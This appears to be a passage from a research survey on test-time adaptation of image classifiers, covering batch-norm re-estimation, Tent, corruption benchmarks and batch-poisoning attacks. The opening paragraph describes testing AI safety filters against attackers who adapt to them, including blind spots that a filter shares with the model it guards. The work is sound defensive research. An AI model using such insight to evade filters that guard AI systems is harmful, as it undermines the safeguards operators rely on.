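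The same comparison would be informative for filters from different families. A tester could build one filter from a Claude model and one from a Llama model, use each filter to guard both models, and let attackers adapt to all four combinations. If each filter missed more of the attacks that beat the model from its own family, shared training would be the likely cause. Shen and colleagues already have some of the data this test needs, since Llama-3.1-8B was one of their 49 models and also did the rewriting or checking for every defence that needed a helper. But it also wrote many of the attacks, so their results could not separate a blind spot the helper shared with the guarded model from one it shared with the attacker.

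## Test-time adaptation when the data shift

Every defence so far was tested against an attacker, so a weak attack could always explain a large gain. Blur, camera noise and bad weather also make classifiers fail, but they don't change in response to a defence. Tests on these shifts therefore rule out a weak attack as the explanation, though ceiling effects, the choice of scale and other differences between base models could still explain a gain.

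*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a model to the unlabelled images it receives while running. On corrupted photographs, it usually raises accuracy by more percentage points in less accurate models, which suggests that adaptation substitutes for robustness in the base model. The pattern is weaker when the gain is measured as a ratio, and it disappears on one dataset. Adaptation also creates a new vulnerability to attack, which adversarial training only partly removes.

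### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals in each channel to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. During training, each layer stores the typical mean and variance of its signals, which it normally reuses at test time. Fog or noise in the images changes the signals, so the stored values no longer fit and later layers receive badly scaled inputs.

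Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, correct this without labels or retraining:

1. Pass a batch of $n$ test images through the network and measure the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ in each channel.
2. Combine them with the stored training values $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$.
3. Normalise each signal $z$ with the result, as $(z-\bar\mu)/\bar\sigma$, and classify the images.

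The second step is a weighted average:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\sigma_t^2}{N+n}$$

The number $N$ sets how much weight the training values get. With a batch of 8 images, they get two-thirds of the weight when $N=16$ and none when $N=0$. A single test image was enough to improve an ordinary classifier when $N$ was 16, and 32 images were enough for most of the benefit. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that updating these statistics helps.

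### Minimising entropy with Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, add a small amount of learning. Their method lowers the *entropy* of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. A 60/40 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. For each batch, Tent does the following:

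1. Normalise the signals with the batch's own mean and variance.
2. Classify the images and compute the average entropy.
3. Take one gradient step to lower it, changing only the scale and shift that each channel applies after normalisation.
4. Keep the new values for the next batch.

These scales and shifts are under 1% of the model's parameters. Lowering the entropy of the model's prediction for a single image would be trivial, since the model could put all its probability on the class it already rates most likely. All the images in a batch share the same parameters, so the model cannot do this for each image separately.

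On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruptions, re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics on the test data cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. Tent relies on confident predictions usually being right, so its benefit could depend on the base model's accuracy.

### Ordinary and corruption-robust ImageNet models

Schneider and colleagues tested re-estimation on models that differed in their robustness to corruption. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives percentage error rates, calculated from the published accuracies for ImageNet-C.

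| Base model | ImageNet-C before | ImageNet-C after | Fall in points | Relative fall | Fall in points on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 60.8 | 49.3 | 11.5 | 19% | 3.9 |
| SIN (stylised images) | 54.8 | 46.9 | 7.9 | 14% | 4.4 |
| AugMix (mixed image alterations) | 51.7 | 40.2 | 11.5 | 22% | 3.2 |
| ANT (adversarial noise) | 49.6 | 42.0 | 7.6 | 15% | 3.0 |
| ANT and SIN | 47.4 | 42.0 | 5.4 | 11% | 1.8 |
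| DeepAugment (altered images) | 47.4 | 38.8 | 8.6 | 18% | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.9 | 35.5 | 6.4 | 15% | 4.3 |
| Assemble Net (several techniques) | 40.8 | 39.2 | 1.6 | 4% | Not tested |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, larger network | 34.8 | 29.7 | 5.1 | 15% | 3.9 |

On ImageNet-C, the more robust models tend to gain fewer points from adaptation. Accuracy before adaptation has a correlation of −0.76 with the gain in points and −0.48 with the relative fall in error. The second correlation could easily be chance, since there are only nine models and several share training methods. The evidence for substitution is therefore much weaker when the benefit is measured in relative terms.

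How much adaptation helps seems to depend on how a model was made robust, as well as on how robust it is. The ANT and SIN model and the DeepAugment model both started with an error rate of 47.4%, but adaptation removed 5.4 points from the first and 8.6 from the second. AugMix started 9 points better than the ordinary model and gained just as much from adaptation as that model did. Perhaps some training methods make the network's statistics less sensitive to corruption, which leaves adaptation less to correct, while others improve the features the network recognises.

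On ImageNet-R, the ordinary model and the most robust one both gained 3.9 points, so in points the defence's benefit simply added to the base model's robustness. The relative gain was slightly larger for the robust model, at 8% against 6%. The same defence on the same models can therefore appear to substitute for robustness under one kind of shift but not under another.

In 2020, the clearest case of a base model's robustness replacing the benefit of test-time adaptation came from large-scale pre-training. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of the ResNeXt-101 network, using an error score relative to an older network, AlexNet. Re-estimation lowered the score from 66.6 to 56.7 for a version trained only on ImageNet. For a version of the same size first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it only fell from 51.7 to 51.6. A larger version with the same pre-training got worse, going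 from 45.7 to 47.3.

They conclude that training on so much data can remove the change in means and variances that adaptation would otherwise correct. If the Instagram images represent corrupted photographs better than ImageNet does, this defence was less useful because the corrupted photographs were closer to the training data. McDonald and colleagues propose the opposite effect for instructions and reasoning.

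Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tested entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predicted labels, in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*. They report improvements for every architecture, model size and type of pre-training they studied, including large-scale pre-training. A strong base model can therefore still benefit from adaptation, though its gain may be smaller than a weak model's.

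### When the base is too strong or too weak

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested one CIFAR-10 classifier on 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Tent cut the average error rate by 30% at the mildest level, from 13.1% to 9.1%, and by 57% at the most severe, from 43.5% to 18.6%. It also raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.4 at the most severe level, compared with 1.5 at the mildest, so a ceiling on accuracy does not explain the difference.

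These results are only indirect evidence about stronger base models, because the corruption changed while the base model stayed the same. Severe corruption probably shifts the network's statistics further, which gives adaptation more to correct. The results do show that adaptation can harm an accurate model. Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, and re-estimation alone lowered it in 7. These conditions were mild changes to properties such as brightness or contrast, and the classifier was already at least 90% accurate on them. The largest reported loss was 1.14 points.

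A base model can also be too weak for Tent to help. Wang and colleagues took a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and adapted it to SVHN's photographed house numbers, which raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, from SVHN to MNIST, adaptation lowered the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. Sharpening predictions that are mostly wrong can reinforce the mistakes, much as majority voting does when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

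Low accuracy at the start does not always have this effect. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised the classifier's accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone raised it to 63.7%, so most predictions were probably already right by the time entropy minimisation could help. The learning step depends on how accurate the model is after normalisation.

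According to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), entropy minimisation can accumulate errors, and the designers of a method called EATA, which filters out very uncertain images, found that adapting to such images can hurt. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's version, the filter left so few images to learn from that the results differed from plain re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average. They saw no method collapse over 256 consecutive batches, although longer or more varied streams might cause a collapse.

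Recent benchmarks mostly compare adaptation methods rather than base models. *Tempora* (2026) tests nine methods on one ResNet-50, so it cannot show how the base model affects the gain from adaptation. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) comes closer by studying how adaptation works with training-time fine-tuning of vision-language models, but fine-tuning a model for a task is different from making it robust.

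In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) found that two adversarially trained models were about 10 points less accurate than an ordinary model on ImageNet-C but caught up after adaptation. The adversarially trained models therefore gained more from adaptation. They count as the more robust models if robustness means resistance to pixel attacks, but if it means accuracy on corrupted images, the result fits the familiar pattern of weaker models gaining more.

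Adaptation can also restore accuracy on clean images that was lost in adversarial training. Clean images are a distribution shift for a model trained on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, one form of pseudo-labelling raised the clean accuracy of four adversarially trained models by an average of 3.35 points. This gain is useful, but it is not an improvement in robustness.

### Malicious images in the batch

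An ordinary classifier handles each image separately, but adaptation lets one user's image change another's result. Suppose the signals in one channel have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker supplies 10 of the 200 images in a batch, each producing a signal of 20. The batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. A signal of 2 in another user's image should stay at 2 after normalisation, but becomes about 0.2.

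Wu and colleagues turned this into an attack. They chose one untouched image in each batch and a wrong label for it, then used PGD to alter the malicious images until the adapted model gave the untouched image that label. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch. This is a strong assumption unless the attacker is an insider.

With 5 malicious images out of 200, the attack on an ImageNet-C classifier succeeded 80.8% of the time against re-estimated statistics and 75.7% against Tent. With 10 malicious images, both rates were above 98%. The attack did not account for Tent's learning step, but a version that did was about equally successful. When changes were limited to 8/255 per pixel, the attacker needed more images, and the success rate was close to 100% with 32.

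The attacker can also try to worsen everyone's results. With re-estimated statistics, twenty malicious images raised the error rate on the rest of the batch from 47.8% to 79.0%. The rate without adaptation was about 60%, so under attack the model did worse than if it had never adapted. The frozen model is immune to this attack, so the harm counts as interference.

Adversarially trained base models reduce the risk. With 8 malicious images, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C was about 80 percentage points lower for two adversarially trained models than for the ordinary one. With 32, however, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on attacked images also disturbs the batch statistics, so the model learns to tolerate such disturbances. They found similar protection on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, but more malicious images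 again overcame it.

They also tested a defence for the adaptation itself, which gives the stored training statistics 60% of the weight and uses only the stored statistics in some of the last layers. With 20 malicious images, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 50% on the ordinary model, and by about 40 points on a hardened one. On the hardened model, the 60% weighting alone brought the rate down to about 20%, which implies that the rate started at no more than about 60% and that the full defence cut it at least threefold.

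The defence therefore compounds the benefit of adversarial training when its effect is measured as a ratio, but substitutes for that training when measured in percentage points. The reduction in odds is larger for the ordinary model because its starting rate was at the ceiling. A test with fewer malicious images would avoid that ceiling and make the comparison more informative.

Research on both attacks and defences has continued. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies an online model that both attackers and ordinary users query, with limits on how much the attacker can alter an image. *MedBN* (2024) seeks an adaptation method that withstands malicious images even when the attacker knows how the defence works.

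### From average shifts to worst-case attacks

A corruption benchmark measures average performance over a fixed set of changes, while an attacker looks for the most damaging one. If $Q$ is the distribution of natural changes $\delta$, all within a set $S$ of permitted changes, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\,L(x+\delta)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}L(x+\delta).$$

A defence can lower the average loss without changing the maximum loss. Models can also rank differently on the two measures, as happened with the adversarially trained ImageNet models that were less accurate on corrupted photographs.

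Wang and colleagues suggested in 2020 that test-time adaptation might also help against attacks. Croce and colleagues' re-tests of adaptive defences offer little support for this, since none of the defences improved a robust base model, although most worked differently from Tent.

Re-estimation corrects a change that the images in a batch share, which makes it weak against an attacker who alters each image differently. Schneider and colleagues found a similar weakness without an attacker. When they mixed different corruptions and severities in the same batches, re-estimation lowered the ordinary model's error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with a fall of 11.5 points when each batch had a single corruption. It also failed on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers find very difficult, where the error rate stayed above 99%.

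The substitution seen with large-scale pre-training is more likely to carry over to attacks, because two methods that remove the same change in a network's signals will overlap whether an attacker or the weather caused that change. But the size of a gain on blurred or noisy photographs is weak evidence of how much would remain if an attacker could choose the images that the model adapts to.
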